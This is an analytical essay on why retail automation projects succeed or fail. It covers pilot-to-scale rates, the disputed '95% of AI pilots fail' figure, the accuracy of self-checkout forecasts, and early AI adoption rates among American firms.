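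Takeoff Technologies, an American specialist in these small units, filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. Its failure doesn't prove that the machines are unprofitable, since a supplier can run out of money before its customers have enough orders. But Fenyo also doubts that small units justify their cost outside places with many shoppers and heavy online demand. Large warehouses do well in much the same places. Kroger seems to agree, because it plans to pilot cheaper in-store automation only in its busiest markets.

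### Volume, ownership and small steps

The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that Amazon and Walmart automated work they already had, while Kroger built much of its capacity for work it hoped to get. When Amazon bought Kiva, it already needed people to pick huge numbers of online orders. Walmart's distribution centres had been supplying its stores for decades, and the stores would need deliveries whether or not a new Symbotic system saved money.

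Owning the whole process may also help. Amazon makes its own robots, designs its warehouses around them and sells the goods stored there, so it can change one part to suit another. Ocado has a similar advantage in Britain. But Walmart owns only part of Symbotic, its robot supplier, and sold its own robotics business to that company. Control over the work may therefore matter more than ownership of the robot maker. Walmart can change the boxes it ships or how stores receive pallets. Kroger needed more grocery orders in Florida, which it couldn't control.

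Expanding in small steps limits the cost of a mistake. Amazon could add robots as orders grew, and Walmart had four years of experience with one warehouse before it committed to 25 more. Kroger planned 20 warehouses before it had run any, then opened eight in less than three years, too quickly to learn much from the first before building the next. Stopping at eight probably saved it from a much larger loss. Ocado's system also allows some gradual growth, as the extra capacity in Detroit shows, but Kroger's contract made it expensive to shrink.

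Of these three explanations, order volume has the best evidence, because Kroger's sites had the same owner, supplier and contract but fared differently. Expanding in small steps comes second. It can't create demand, but it lets a firm discover that demand is too low when it has one half-empty warehouse instead of eight. Ownership has the weakest evidence, since Walmart has gone furthest with a supplier it doesn't control.

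## What share of pilots reach full scale?

The *pilot-to-scale rate* is the share of pilots that end in a rollout. It depends on what counts as a pilot, what counts as scale and how long one waits. For the retail cases in the earlier sections, it can be 20% or 100%, depending on these choices. The best-known figures for AI, including the claim that 95% of pilots fail, measure different things. Better data come from a study of American cities, which kept using 27% of the measures they had tested in randomised trials.

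### Choices that change the answer

Walmart and Symbotic spent four years on one automated distribution centre in Florida before they announced any more. Judged after three years, that pilot would have counted as a failure, but within five it had led to a rollout. Self-checkout spread even more slowly at first. Ten years after its first use in 1992, only 17.5% of American food retailers had it in even one store.

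The share depends just as much on how scale is defined. In 2024 Taco Bell planned to add voice ordering to hundreds of restaurants, and it did. But the system is still in only a little over a tenth of its American restaurants, so the company met its plan without completing a rollout.

It is also unclear when an experiment becomes a pilot. Suppose a chain tries 20 ideas in one shop each, extends five to 50 shops, and rolls out four of those. Its pilot-to-scale rate is 20% if the one-shop trials count as pilots, and 80% if only the 50-shop trials do.

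Some technologies also continue with a different company or supplier after a project ends. Walmart gave up its shelf-scanning robots, and Schnucks later ordered robots from a competing manufacturer. McDonald's ended its voice-ordering test with IBM and is now testing a system powered by Google. In these cases, a count of failed projects would be two higher than a count of failed technologies.

### Eleven retail cases

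The table lists eleven of the larger cases. For machines that are still spreading, the peak is simply the latest count.

| Technology and firm | Planned sites | Peak sites | Years from pilot to peak | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checkout, Walmart | No known target | Almost all stores | About 25 | In use |
| Self-checkout, Dollar General | No known target | Over 14,000 | At least 4 | Removed or limited in about 12,000 stores in 2024 |
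| Checkout-free shops, Amazon Go | Up to 3,000 | A few dozen | About 6 | Closed |
| Checkout-free system, Amazon Fresh | No known target | At least 47 | Up to 4 | Closed |
| Shelf-scanning robots, Walmart | 1,000 | 500 | Up to 5 | Removed |
| Collection towers, Walmart | No known target | Over 1,500 | Not known | Removed |
| Voice ordering, McDonald's with IBM | Test only | Over 100 | About 2 | Removed |
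| Voice ordering, Taco Bell | Hundreds more than its first 100 | Over 890 | At least 2 | In use |
| Robot warehouses, Kroger | 20 | 8 | About 2.5 | Five open |
| Automated distribution centres, Walmart | 42 | Not known (about 60% of stores supplied in late 2025) | 9 so far | In use and expanding |
| Warehouse robots, Amazon | No known target | 1 million robots | 13 | In use |

Of the five projects with a known target, only Taco Bell's (20%) had clearly met it by late 2026, and its target was the vaguest. If Walmart finishes its distribution centres, the share will rise to 40%. Amazon Go fell furthest short, but it may be unfair to call its 3,000 shops a plan, because Amazon was reportedly only considering them.

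Six of the eleven projects (55%) were still in use, but only four had avoided a large cutback. If we count technologies instead of projects, all six succeeded, since barcode scanners, self-checkout, checkout-free shops, shelf-scanning robots, voice ordering and robot warehouses have each found lasting users somewhere.

None of these percentages is a good estimate for retail as a whole. Even if the eleven projects were a random sample, six in eleven would fit a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 79%. The sample is not random, because the projects are all well known and seven of them belong to Walmart or Amazon. Counting Amazon's two chains of shops as one project would raise the share in use from 55% to 60%.

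The table does show that large rollouts don't always last. Walmart removed all of its collection towers, while Kroger had far fewer robot warehouses and still runs most of them.

### Missing failures and famous ones

Firms tend to end pilots quietly, so counting announcements overstates the success rate. Suppose 30 of 100 pilots lead to rollouts. If the firms publicise all 30 but only ten of the other 70, anyone counting announcements will get a success rate of 75%.

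Press coverage can also make the estimate too low. Kroger's expensive closures made news, but supermarkets' continued use of barcode scanners does not. A journalist who collected the ten most expensive failures and the two best-known successes from the same 100 pilots would get a success rate of 17%. To avoid both problems, a researcher needs a complete list of pilots made before anyone knew the outcomes.

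### Where "95% of AI pilots fail" comes from

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, July 2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. The authors worked with Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. By late August, Forbes, Fortune and Inc. had run headlines that turned the finding into a 95% failure rate for AI projects or pilots.

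Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They called their findings preliminary. The leaders surveyed were not a random sample of business leaders, and public descriptions of AI projects usually omit the projects' effect on profit.

Critics could not work out how the 95% was calculated. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who read the document several times without finding support for the figure. The closest figure Werbach found was that 5% of custom AI tools for businesses had succeeded, meaning they had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money would therefore count as a failure.

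The report's own chart suggests a much higher success rate for pilots. In it, 60% of organisations had investigated tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. If all three are shares of the same organisations, a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. But Raynovich points out that the chart doesn't make clear what the 5% is a share of. The equivalent figure for successful implementation of general-purpose chatbots was 40%.

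Raynovich also thinks the project has an agenda, because it promotes the kind of AI agents that would supposedly fix the problem. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the NANDA researchers blamed the failures on AI systems that don't retain feedback or adapt to their context. That may well be true, but it also gives firms a reason to buy new AI systems. Raynovich's own evidence is a database of more than 130 case studies of firms that benefited from AI, which Raynovich admits can't measure a failure rate either.

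### What S&P Global counted

The other famous figure, 42%, has a much clearer origin. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports a survey of 1,006 business and IT professionals in North America and Europe. Respondents at 42% of companies said that most of their organisation's AI projects in proof of concept (an early trial of whether an idea works) were abandoned before production, up from 17% a year earlier. According to an S&P Global (2025) summary, the rate had been falling before that increase.

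Firms were starting more projects and using more AI, even as they dropped more projects. Among respondents, 60% said their organisation had put generative AI into use, more than the 47% that had expected to do so a year earlier. The 42% therefore doesn't show that these firms gave up on AI. The answers date from October and November 2024, so they reflect experience with much weaker models than those of 2026.

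The share of firms that drop most of their projects can exaggerate a change. If every firm scrapped 45% of its projects one year and 55% the next, that share would jump from zero to 100%. The average percentage of projects scrapped is more informative. Companies scrapped an average of 46% of their proofs of concept, so slightly more than half survived or were still in progress.

Companies with above-average failure rates were 41% more likely to name customer resistance as a concern and 36% more likely to name staff resistance. Resistance may have caused some projects to fail, or people may have resisted because the projects were bad.

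### What later surveys found

Four more recent surveys come from S&P Global (2026), Deloitte (*State of AI in the Enterprise*, 2026), McKinsey (*The state of AI in 2026*, 2026) and the software vendor Orgvue (reported in Mitchell, *Most AI projects stall at pilot stage, survey finds*, 2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, August–September 2025 | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries | 25% of organisations had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production |
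| S&P Global, published March 2026 | IT and business professionals | Organisations had terminated 26% of their AI initiatives on average |
| Orgvue, published May 2026 | Over 1,100 senior decision-makers | 78% of organisations had seen AI projects fail or stall in the pilot stage |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | 44% of organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% |

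Orgvue's 78% counts organisations that have had any such trouble, so it isn't directly comparable to NANDA's 95%. A firm that runs six pilots, each with a three-in-four chance of success, has an 82% chance that at least one will fail. Many firms run more than six. According to beSpacific's *Omdia’s 2025 AI Market Maturity Survey Data*, 40% of enterprises had between 6 and 20 proofs of concept and another 18% had between 21 and 50.

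The 46% and 26% figures in S&P Global's surveys measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that failures nearly halved. The first figure covers projects abandoned before production. The second includes some that firms shut down after launch, and many of the other projects were too recent to have a clear result. For energy companies and utilities, S&P Global reports that 37% of the past year's initiatives were running and delivering value and 34% had ended. The remaining 29% were presumably somewhere in between. The 34% includes 9% that firms had switched off after deployment, or about one for every four that were running successfully.

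A reasonable guess from these surveys is that between a third and a half of AI pilots reach production. Fewer reach full scale, because a project in production may be used in only one department. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) reports that many projects remain in limited deployment, although firms think most of them deliver value.

Pilots stall partly because full deployment takes more work, according to Deloitte. A small team can run a pilot in a few months on data cleaned up for the purpose. Full deployment needs security reviews, connections to older systems and permanent maintenance, and a job that managers expected to take three months can take 18. Even so, 54% of Deloitte's respondents expected to have at least 40% of their experiments in production within three to six months. That would have more than doubled the share of respondents at that level in half a year,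 which looks optimistic.

AI use has spread, but the share of organisations reporting a profit from it has not yet grown. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. This is much higher than NANDA's 5%, but McKinsey counted any contribution, however small, and relied on respondents' own estimates.

Some firms are also cutting back after deployment. A 2026 KPMG survey found that 49% of respondents had reduced their rollouts of AI agents when costs exceeded value, PPC Land reports. KPMG thinks firms are becoming more selective, not losing confidence. An earlier survey by Gartner (2025) found that 45% of leaders at organisations with a lot of AI experience kept their projects running for at least three years, compared with 20% at those with little. Deloitte, McKinsey, KPMG and Gartner all sell advice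 on this subject, so they benefit if clients believe that AI is valuable but difficult to get right.

### Figures for retail

Survey results for retailers also depend on what is asked. In Deloitte's *State of AI in retail and CPG*, an undated survey of 200 executives at retailers and makers of consumer goods, only 7% to 10% reported enterprise-wide deployment, and 16.5% could put a number on their return. Retailers had more AI projects in production than in pilots. Retail TouchPoints' *Nvidia Survey* (2026) reports that 58% of firms in the same two industries were actively deploying AI, up from 42% in 2024, and that 89% of respondents said it was helping to raise revenue. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on. Even so, the two surveys may disagree less than they seem to, because firms can believe that AI raises their revenue without being able to say by how much.

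Coresight Research's *Self-Service Technology* (2026) found that 23% of 150 American retail executives worked for chains that had fully scaled self-service across their stores. Self-service here includes self-checkout, ordering kiosks, smart trolleys and hand-held scanners. The report also cites a 2025 survey by Bain & Company and Vusion in which 55% of large global retailers had rolled out self-checkout at scale. Two equipment makers were partners in the Coresight report. It surveyed only executives who knew the technology well, so chains that had tried it and abandoned it were probably less likely to take part.

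None of these surveys followed a set of retail pilots from start to finish. The best example of that comes from local government.

### What American cities did with their own results

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that advises governments, helps cities test small changes to letters and emails, known as nudges. For example, a shorter letter about a traffic fine might persuade more people to pay. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) uses records of all 73 randomised trials that the team's North American office ran with 30 American cities between 2015 and 2019, so its sample includes any failures that were never publicised.

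In each trial, residents were randomly assigned to receive the nudge or not, so the difference in behaviour between the two groups measured its effect. The nudges worked fairly well, raising the outcome the city cared about, such as the share of people paying on time, by an average of 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 15%. Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department whether it had kept using the nudge. Departments had kept using it after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

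| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Nudge appeared to do harm | 25% |
| Nudge appeared to help, but not significantly | 25% |
| Nudge helped significantly | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City's contact person had left | 19% |
| City's contact person still worked there | 33% |
| City created a new letter or email for the trial | 12% |
| City changed a letter or email it already sent | 67% |

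Cities were almost as likely to adopt a nudge that had seemed to backfire as one that had clearly worked. The size of the effect may have mattered more. The gap in adoption rates between 17% and 38% is not statistically significant, but each third of the sample contains only about 24 trials, too few to rule out a real difference.

By far the best predictor of whether a city kept using a letter or email after its trial was whether it already sent one before. If it did, staff only had to change the wording, and they kept the new version after 14 of 21 trials. If the city had created the letter for the trial, someone had to make sending it a permanent part of the job. That happened after only 6 of 52 trials, and in the rest the city stopped sending anything. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked researchers and nudge specialists to predict the results. These forecasters came close on the overall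 rate, predicting 32%, but they expected a gap of only 11 percentage points between new and existing letters, when the real gap was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. Printing costs don't explain it, because it was similar for emails and other online messages. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, because it also appeared between trials within the same city. But trials weren't randomly assigned to new or existing letters, so the existing letters may have dealt with matters that cities cared about more. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful nudges, priority from decision-makers was a leading answer, and stronger evidence was among the least popular.

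Adopting every effective nudge would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the cities gained only about 0.9 because of inertia.

Other studies listed by DellaVigna and colleagues found rates both below and above 27%. In those studies, 24% of 41 development projects went on to reach more than a million people, 54% of 633 Chinese policy experiments became national policy, and 14% of Pakistani football makers took up a more efficient way to make balls. A new letter is much easier to adopt than a new machine because it costs little, doesn't have to be built and creates no risk of shoplifting. On the other hand, a shop that saves on wages keeps the money, so it has a stronger reason than a city department to act on a good result.

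Retail has some parallels to the advantage of changing something that already exists. Sam's Club added shelf scanners to its floor scrubbers, and Walmart automated its existing distribution centres. But cost and demand also favoured these projects, so inertia is at most part of the explanation.

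## How well did forecasts predict these outcomes?

Since 2009 the research firm RBR, now part of Datos Insights, has regularly forecast how many self-checkout machines shops would have about six years later. Its first forecast was double the real number. Its late-2010s forecasts were too low, two of them probably by more than half. A diffusion model would have done even worse at that stage. Other forecasts are based on what machines can do. In 2013 the most famous of these gave American cashiers a 97% probability of being automatable, but ten years later there were about as many of them.

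### Fifteen forecasts for one machine

In July 2009, RBR counted 92,600 self-checkout terminals installed at the end of 2008 and expected 430,000 by the end of 2014, according to VARinsights' *Self-Checkout Terminals To Quadruple By 2014* (2009). The actual figure for 2014 was 210,000, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout industry experiences growth, report says* (2015).

RBR's press releases seldom give a count for the years after 2014, so most of the later outcomes are less certain. The Wise Marketer reported that RBR expected growth of 53% from 2016, to nearly 400,000 machines, which implies about 260,000 in 2016. RBR expected the 2019 number to triple at most by 2025, reaching the 1.2 million that NCR (2020) announced, which implies about 400,000 in 2019. The estimates from 2020 onwards add up the last seven years of shipments, which assumes that every machine lasts seven years.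 The same sum for 2019, with a guess of 30,000 shipments for 2014, also comes to about 400,000.

| Forecast made | Machines forecast | For the end of | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 430,000 | 2014 | 210,000 | 105% too high |
| October 2010 | 381,800 | 2015 | about 235,000 (implied) | 62% too high |
| October 2011 | 325,000 | 2016 | about 260,000 (implied) | 25% too high |
| July 2013 | 320,000 | 2018 | 310,000 to 340,000 (implied) | about right |
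| August 2014 | 325,000 | 2019 | about 400,000 (implied) | 19% too low |
| July 2015 | 335,000 | 2020 | about 550,000 (estimate) | 39% too low |
| 2017 | nearly 400,000 | 2022 | about 880,000 (estimate) | 55% too low |
| 2018 | 445,000 | 2023 | about 1.05 million (estimate) | 58% too low |
| 2019 | 675,000 | 2024 | about 1.19 million (estimate) | 43% too low |
| 2020 | 1.2 million | 2025 | about 1.33 million (estimate) | 10% too low |
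| 2021 | 1.5 million | 2026 | not yet known | |
| 2023 | over 1.9 million | 2028 | not yet known | |
| 2024 | 2 million | 2029 | not yet known | |
| 2025 | over 2.1 million | 2030 | not yet known | |
| 2026 | nearly 2.3 million | 2031 | not yet known | |

The 2018 forecast comes from a Toshiba announcement on Business Wire, and the 2021 forecast comes from Progressive Grocer's *Self-Checkout Installations Surged 25% in 2020*. The forecasts for 2023 to 2025 come from Datos Insights' *Established Vendors and New Entrants Compete in Buoyant Self-Checkout Market*, *Refreshes and Rollouts Lead to a Record Year for Self-Checkout* and *Retailers Invest in Self-checkout Solutions Despite Shrinkage Concerns*.

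If machines last only five years, the estimate for 2025 falls to about 1.04 million, and the 1.2 million forecast becomes 16% too high. The forecasts for 2020 to 2024 would still be too low, by between 31% and 51%. A wider definition of self-checkout may also explain some of the later errors. Many Japanese shops use a "semi-self-service" system, in which an employee scans the goods and the customer pays at a machine. If RBR now counts more of these machines than it used to, its older forecasts were more accurate than they appear.

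### Too high at first

RBR had good reasons for its optimism in 2009. One employee could watch four or more self-checkout machines, and each machine took up less than half the space of a staffed till. High wages in North America and Western Europe made the savings larger. RBR also understood why some countries lagged. Labour was cheaper in Brazil and unions there opposed the machines, while many people in Japan thought self-checkout meant worse service.

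The forecast depended on very fast growth outside North America. More than half of the expected increase had to come from regions with only a fifth of the world's machines. RBR expected North America to grow by 20% a year, which would have taken it from 74,000 machines to about 221,000. It expected Western Europe to have 32% of the 2014 total, or about 138,000 machines. To get there from 15,000, Western Europe would have had to grow by 45% a year for six years. Asia-Pacific would have had to grow by 63% a year.

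The forecast started well. The self-checkout markets in Western Europe and Asia-Pacific both grew by more than 50% in 2009, though North America's grew by only about 14%, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Global self-checkout market grew 23% in 2009* (2010). But in 2010 shipments to Western Europe rose by just 9%, to 12,700, when the region needed about 23,000 a year to reach the forecast. All of Europe had 117,000 machines at the end of 2019, according to DW's *Our love-hate relationship with self-checkouts* (2022), fewer than RBR had expected Western Europe alone to have five years earlier. DW's figure may be a little low, since it includes fewer than 3,000 machines in Germany, where the EHI counted 4,760.

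Comparing the forecast with shipments would have raised doubts in 2009. Shops would have had to add about 56,000 machines a year to go from 92,600 to 430,000 in six years, even if they scrapped none. Makers had shipped only 22,800 in 2008. By 2012 they were shipping 27,000 a year, and chains such as Albertsons LLC and Big Y had removed machines from about 160 stores.

### Then too low

RBR cut its forecasts as growth slowed. By 2014 it expected only 325,000 machines in 2019, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout scans the globe* (2014). Three years earlier, it had predicted the same number for 2016. The next table compares four forecasts with the growth RBR had just seen and the growth that followed over the six years to the target date.

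| Forecast made | Growth in the latest year | Yearly growth forecast | Yearly growth that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 28% | 29% | 15% |
| 2010 | 23% | 23% | 13% |
| 2014 | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| 2015 | 10% | 8% | about 17% |

The growth that followed was fairly steady, at 13% to 17% a year, while the forecasts ranged from 8% to 29%. RBR interviews the industry and surely did more than extend the previous year's growth rate, but its forecasts were close to what doing only that would have given. Retailers' plans for the next few years probably resemble what they have just done, so asking them may not add much.

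In 2015 RBR correctly identified several of the markets where growth would come from, but it expected far too little growth from them. It predicted that chains such as Target would revive American sales and saw potential in China and Russia. American shipments then rose by about 155% in 2016, Retail Dive reported, as Target and others refitted their checkouts, and activity in Russia doubled. China received 9,000 machines in 2018, partly because of a push towards cashless payment, according to EuroShop.mag.

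The minimum wage rises that encouraged Canadian and South Korean shops to buy machines would have been harder to foresee, as would the return of Albertsons and Costco after they had pulled back. Nobody forecasting in 2015 could have known about the pandemic, but the forecasts were already too low before it began. There were about 400,000 machines at the end of 2019, and RBR had predicted 325,000.

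The machines also changed. Models that don't take cash rose from 55% of shipments in 2020 to 71% in 2024. They need no cash module, an expensive part that often needs maintenance. Cheaper machines pay for themselves in smaller shops, as barcode scanners did when their price fell, and may do the same in countries with lower wages. Brazil had only a handful of machines in 2009, and hardly anyone used them, but by 2024 it was receiving record numbers.

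The 2018 forecast was the least accurate of the low ones, and it was low even given what was known at the time. RBR predicted an installed base of 445,000 machines in 2023. If machines last seven years, that meant makers would ship about 64,000 a year until then. They had shipped a record 63,000 in 2017, so RBR was in effect predicting that the market would stop growing. In 2020, it forecast 1.2 million machines for 2025, almost three times its earlier figure for 2023.

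RBR sells research to the industry it forecasts, and machine makers like to quote it, so it has some reason to be optimistic. That might explain its forecasts of 2009 to 2011, but not the six years of forecasts that were too low. A few large buyers also make the total hard to predict. Walmart's 10,000 machines in 2013, which Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout market to grow by 16 percent, new report says* (2015) also mentions, were about 30% of world shipments that year. An analyst who understood the economics of checkout could still have been badly wrong about when Walmart would sign.

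### Other firms' forecasts

Rival research firms appear to have done no better. Wynne-Jones reports in *Self-Checkout Market To Be Worth $6bn By 2026, Study Finds* that Global Market Insights expected yearly shipments to pass 150,000 by the end of 2026, but RBR counted 175,000 shipments already in 2020.

In 2015 Infiniti Research forecast growth of 16%, presumably per year, between 2015 and 2019. This was close to the growth in the number of machines in use, which was about 14% a year, but far too low for shipments, which roughly quadrupled over the period, from about 29,000 to 120,000.

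The firms disagree even about how many machines were already in use. Technavio, another research firm, put the number at nearly half a million in May 2022, DW reported. RBR's shipment figures imply more than 600,000 by the end of 2021, even if machines last only five years. Technavio expected 18% growth, but the number of machines this would produce depends heavily on which total is the starting point.

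### Forecasts of yearly shipments

RBR also forecast how many machines makers would ship. The first two rows below come from Retail Customer Experience's *Study* (2011), and the third comes from its *Retailers shaking up self-checkout offerings as deployments increase* (2013). The 2012 figure combines the growth rates RBR expected for 2011 and 2012.

| Forecast made | Shipments forecast | For | Outcome | Error |
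|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | about 37,000 | 2012 | 27,000 | 37% too high |
| October 2011 | over 60,000 | 2016 | 49,000 | at least 22% too high |
| July 2013 | 60,000 | 2018 | over 80,000 | at least 25% too low |
| 2022 | over 300,000 | 2027 | nearly 220,000 by 2025 | not yet known |
| 2024 | over 370,000 | 2029 | nearly 220,000 by 2025 | not yet known |

The errors change direction, as they did for the installed base. RBR's forecast for 2012 was made only about 14 months ahead and was still more than a third too high, so the errors didn't come only from forecasting far ahead.

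The last two forecasts now look too high. Payments Dive reported the forecast of 300,000 shipments in 2027 when shipments stood at 200,000, and four years later they had grown by only about a tenth. They would have to grow by 17% a year in 2026 and 2027 to reach 300,000. Datos Insights' *Competition in the growing self-checkout market remains fierce* forecast 370,000 for 2029, which would require growth of about 14% a year from 2025. Shipments grew by 7% in 2025, which was a good year.

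The forecast of nearly 2.3 million machines by 2031 has the same weakness. Datos Insights expects labour shortages, computer vision and new kinds of customer, such as fashion shops and pharmacies, to keep demand growing. If machines last seven years, makers would have to ship an average of about 347,000 a year from 2026 to 2031 to reach that total. If shipments instead keep growing at 2.4% a year, as they have since 2021, there will be about 1.65 million machines in 2031, and the forecast will be almost 40% too high. The forecast could still be right without a boom in shipments if newer machines last about ten years.

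### Would a diffusion model have done better?

By 2014 RBR had published enough counts to fit a logistic curve. The best fit to the year-end counts from 2008 to 2014, leaving out 2011, has a ceiling of about 320,000 machines, a speed β of 0.26 and a midpoint in mid-2012. It comes within 700 machines of every count. Anyone looking at that curve in 2015 would have thought self-checkout was well past the steepest part of its S-curve and two-thirds of the way to saturation.

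The curve predicts 244,000 machines in 2016, a little below the 260,000 that shops probably had. Its later predictions are far too low. It predicts 279,000 for 2019, when shops had about 400,000, and 310,000 for 2025, when they probably had well over a million. Makers shipped 375,000 machines in 2020 and 2021 alone, which is more than the curve's upper limit for the total number in shops.

The close fit was misleading because the counts barely constrained the ceiling. Early in an S-curve, slow growth toward a high ceiling looks much like fast growth toward a low one. A curve with a ceiling of 500,000 also comes within about 3,300 machines of every count. RBR gave the 2010 count only as "exceeding 130,000", so a forecaster could hardly have used the data to choose between the two curves.

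This is a known fault of the Bass model, of which the logistic curve is a special case. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien examined it in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), using real adoption data and simulated data whose true ceiling they knew. Estimates from early data tended to put the ceiling too low, often close to the number of adopters in the last year observed, and to make copying look stronger than it was. As later years were added, the estimated ceiling rose and the estimated copying effect shrank. The simulations show that the estimates go wrong even when the market follows the model exactly. In real markets the ceiling can also move, as it did for scanners and self-checkout when the equipment improved.

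More data helps, but Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Bass pointed out in a 1990 review that by the time there are enough observations to estimate the model reliably, the forecast is no longer much use. The model may be more helpful before launch, when a forecaster can borrow values for p and q from similar products. The forecaster then has to estimate the ceiling separately, for example by counting the shops where the machine would be profitable. That estimate can still be wrong, but the forecaster at least has to justify it.

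Simple rules are a useful baseline for judging the forecasts. The table shows what several methods would have predicted for the end of two six-year periods, using only the data available at the start of each.

| Method | Prediction for 2014, from 2008 | Prediction for 2020, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of machines each year | 214,000 | 324,000 |
| Grow by the same percentage each year | 407,000 | 371,000 |
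| RBR's forecast | 430,000 | 335,000 |
| Logistic curve | too few counts to fit one | 288,000 |
| Outcome | 210,000 | about 550,000 |

In the first period, a straight line would have been almost exactly right, and RBR's forecast was the least accurate. In the second, every method's forecast was much too low, and the logistic curve's was the worst. The straight line's success was partly luck, since nothing in 2009 showed that it was the right method to choose, and it failed six years later. RBR's knowledge of the industry did very little to improve its accuracy. Still, RBR could raise its forecast when Target or Lidl placed an order, whereas someone fitting a curve can't tell such an order from noise until several more years of data confirm it.

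### The 97% cashier

The forecasts so far extrapolate from a machine's past sales, but *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, starts from the tasks that make up a job. With help from machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then fitted a statistical model relating these judgments to nine features of a job, including the need for dexterity, originality, persuasion and care for others. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, which was 97% for cashiers.

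The 97% figure means that a cashier's job closely resembled jobs that Frey, Osborne and their colleagues had judged fully automatable. It isn't the share of cashiers who would lose their jobs, or the share of a cashier's work that machines could do. If the researchers' judgements were too optimistic, the model's estimate for cashiers would have been too high as well.

Frey and Osborne thought that jobs with high scores might be automatable within a decade or two, but they didn't estimate how many would disappear. They expected the pace to depend also on wages, regulation and public resistance, which they left out of the model. These factors mattered a great deal at the checkout, and so did the cost of theft. Cashiers help prevent theft by scanning every item, which a study of their tasks could easily miss.

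If the 97% is read as a forecast of job losses within ten years, it implies about 100,000 cashiers in the United States by 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers counted about 3.3 million in both 2013 and 2023, with a peak of roughly 3.6 million in between. Fortune (2023) gives much lower figures, 1.4 million in 2019 and 1.2 million in 2023, which probably cover only some cashiers. The number of cashiers fell after 2019 by about 8% in the survey and 14% in Fortune's figures.

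The Bureau's own forecast was far more accurate than that misreading. In 2013 it projected that the number of cashiers would grow by about 3% between 2012 and 2022, and the number hardly changed. Fortune reported that by 2023 the Bureau expected a 10% fall over the next decade, and that self-checkout and online sales were the main reasons for the decline so far. Nobody has a precise estimate of how many cashiers self-checkout machines have replaced. Online orders also reduce the work for cashiers, but they create work for the people who pick them.

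Cashier jobs held up partly because self-checkout does a smaller share of the work than of the transactions. It mostly handles small purchases, and staff have to watch the machines. Many cashiers work in places such as petrol stations and cafés, where self-checkout arrived late. Total sales can also grow, which creates more work.

It is harder to say whether Frey and Osborne were right on their own terms. Their 97% estimate has some support, since customers already scanned and paid without a cashier in 2013 and Amazon later built shops that charged people automatically. But self-checkout hands much of the cashier's work to the customer rather than to a machine, and Amazon's system relied heavily on human reviewers, at least in 2022. No machine in wide use yet does everything a cashier does, including checking ages, sorting out failed payments and noticing unpaid goods. A fairer reading is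 that most of the job could be automated, but the rest was expensive to automate.

RBR's forecast could be proved wrong because it gave a quantity and a year. Frey and Osborne's 97% estimate for cashiers gave neither, so it wouldn't be strictly refuted even if every cashier in America kept their job. If the Bureau's latest projection holds, about 3 million Americans will still be working as cashiers in 2033, twenty years after Frey and Osborne's study.

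## Do the delays seen in retail carry over to AI?

Some of the delays carry over. AI software needs no new building or checkout, and a chain can turn it on in every shop at once, so two of the longest delays in retail mostly disappear. Catching mistakes and reorganising work still take time and money, especially when an AI system acts for a firm without an employee checking each step. Robots run by AI face nearly all the delays that shops and warehouses did. So far AI has reached individual workers faster than computers did, but firms have been slower to build it into their work.

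### How many firms use it?

About 24% of American businesses with employees were using AI by October 2026, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). The figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the table, the spring 2025 figure is from *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025), and the last three are from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the Census results by the consultant Kent Applied.

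| Survey | What the question covered | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Spring 2025 | Same | about 7% |
| October 2025 | Same | 10% |
| Mid-November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early October 2026 | Same | 24.6% |
| Start of November 2026 | Same, but with AI renamed | 25.0% |

The jump from 10% to 17% in late 2025 came from the broader question, so the figures don't show that use grew almost sevenfold in three years. The latest change of wording followed an executive order. Firms now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording seems to have made little difference to the answers.

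Retailers are less likely to use AI than firms overall. In May 2026 about 14% of retail firms used it, compared with just under 20% of all firms, and 17% of retail firms expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures count a corner shop the same as Walmart, and large firms are much more likely to use AI. By October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.3% of those with fewer than five. Large shops also bought barcode scanners first, because small ones couldn't recover the cost. Cost can't be the main reason for the gap in AI use, since a small firm can buy a single subscription. Large firms are more likely to count as users because they have more people and departments, and only one has to use AI.

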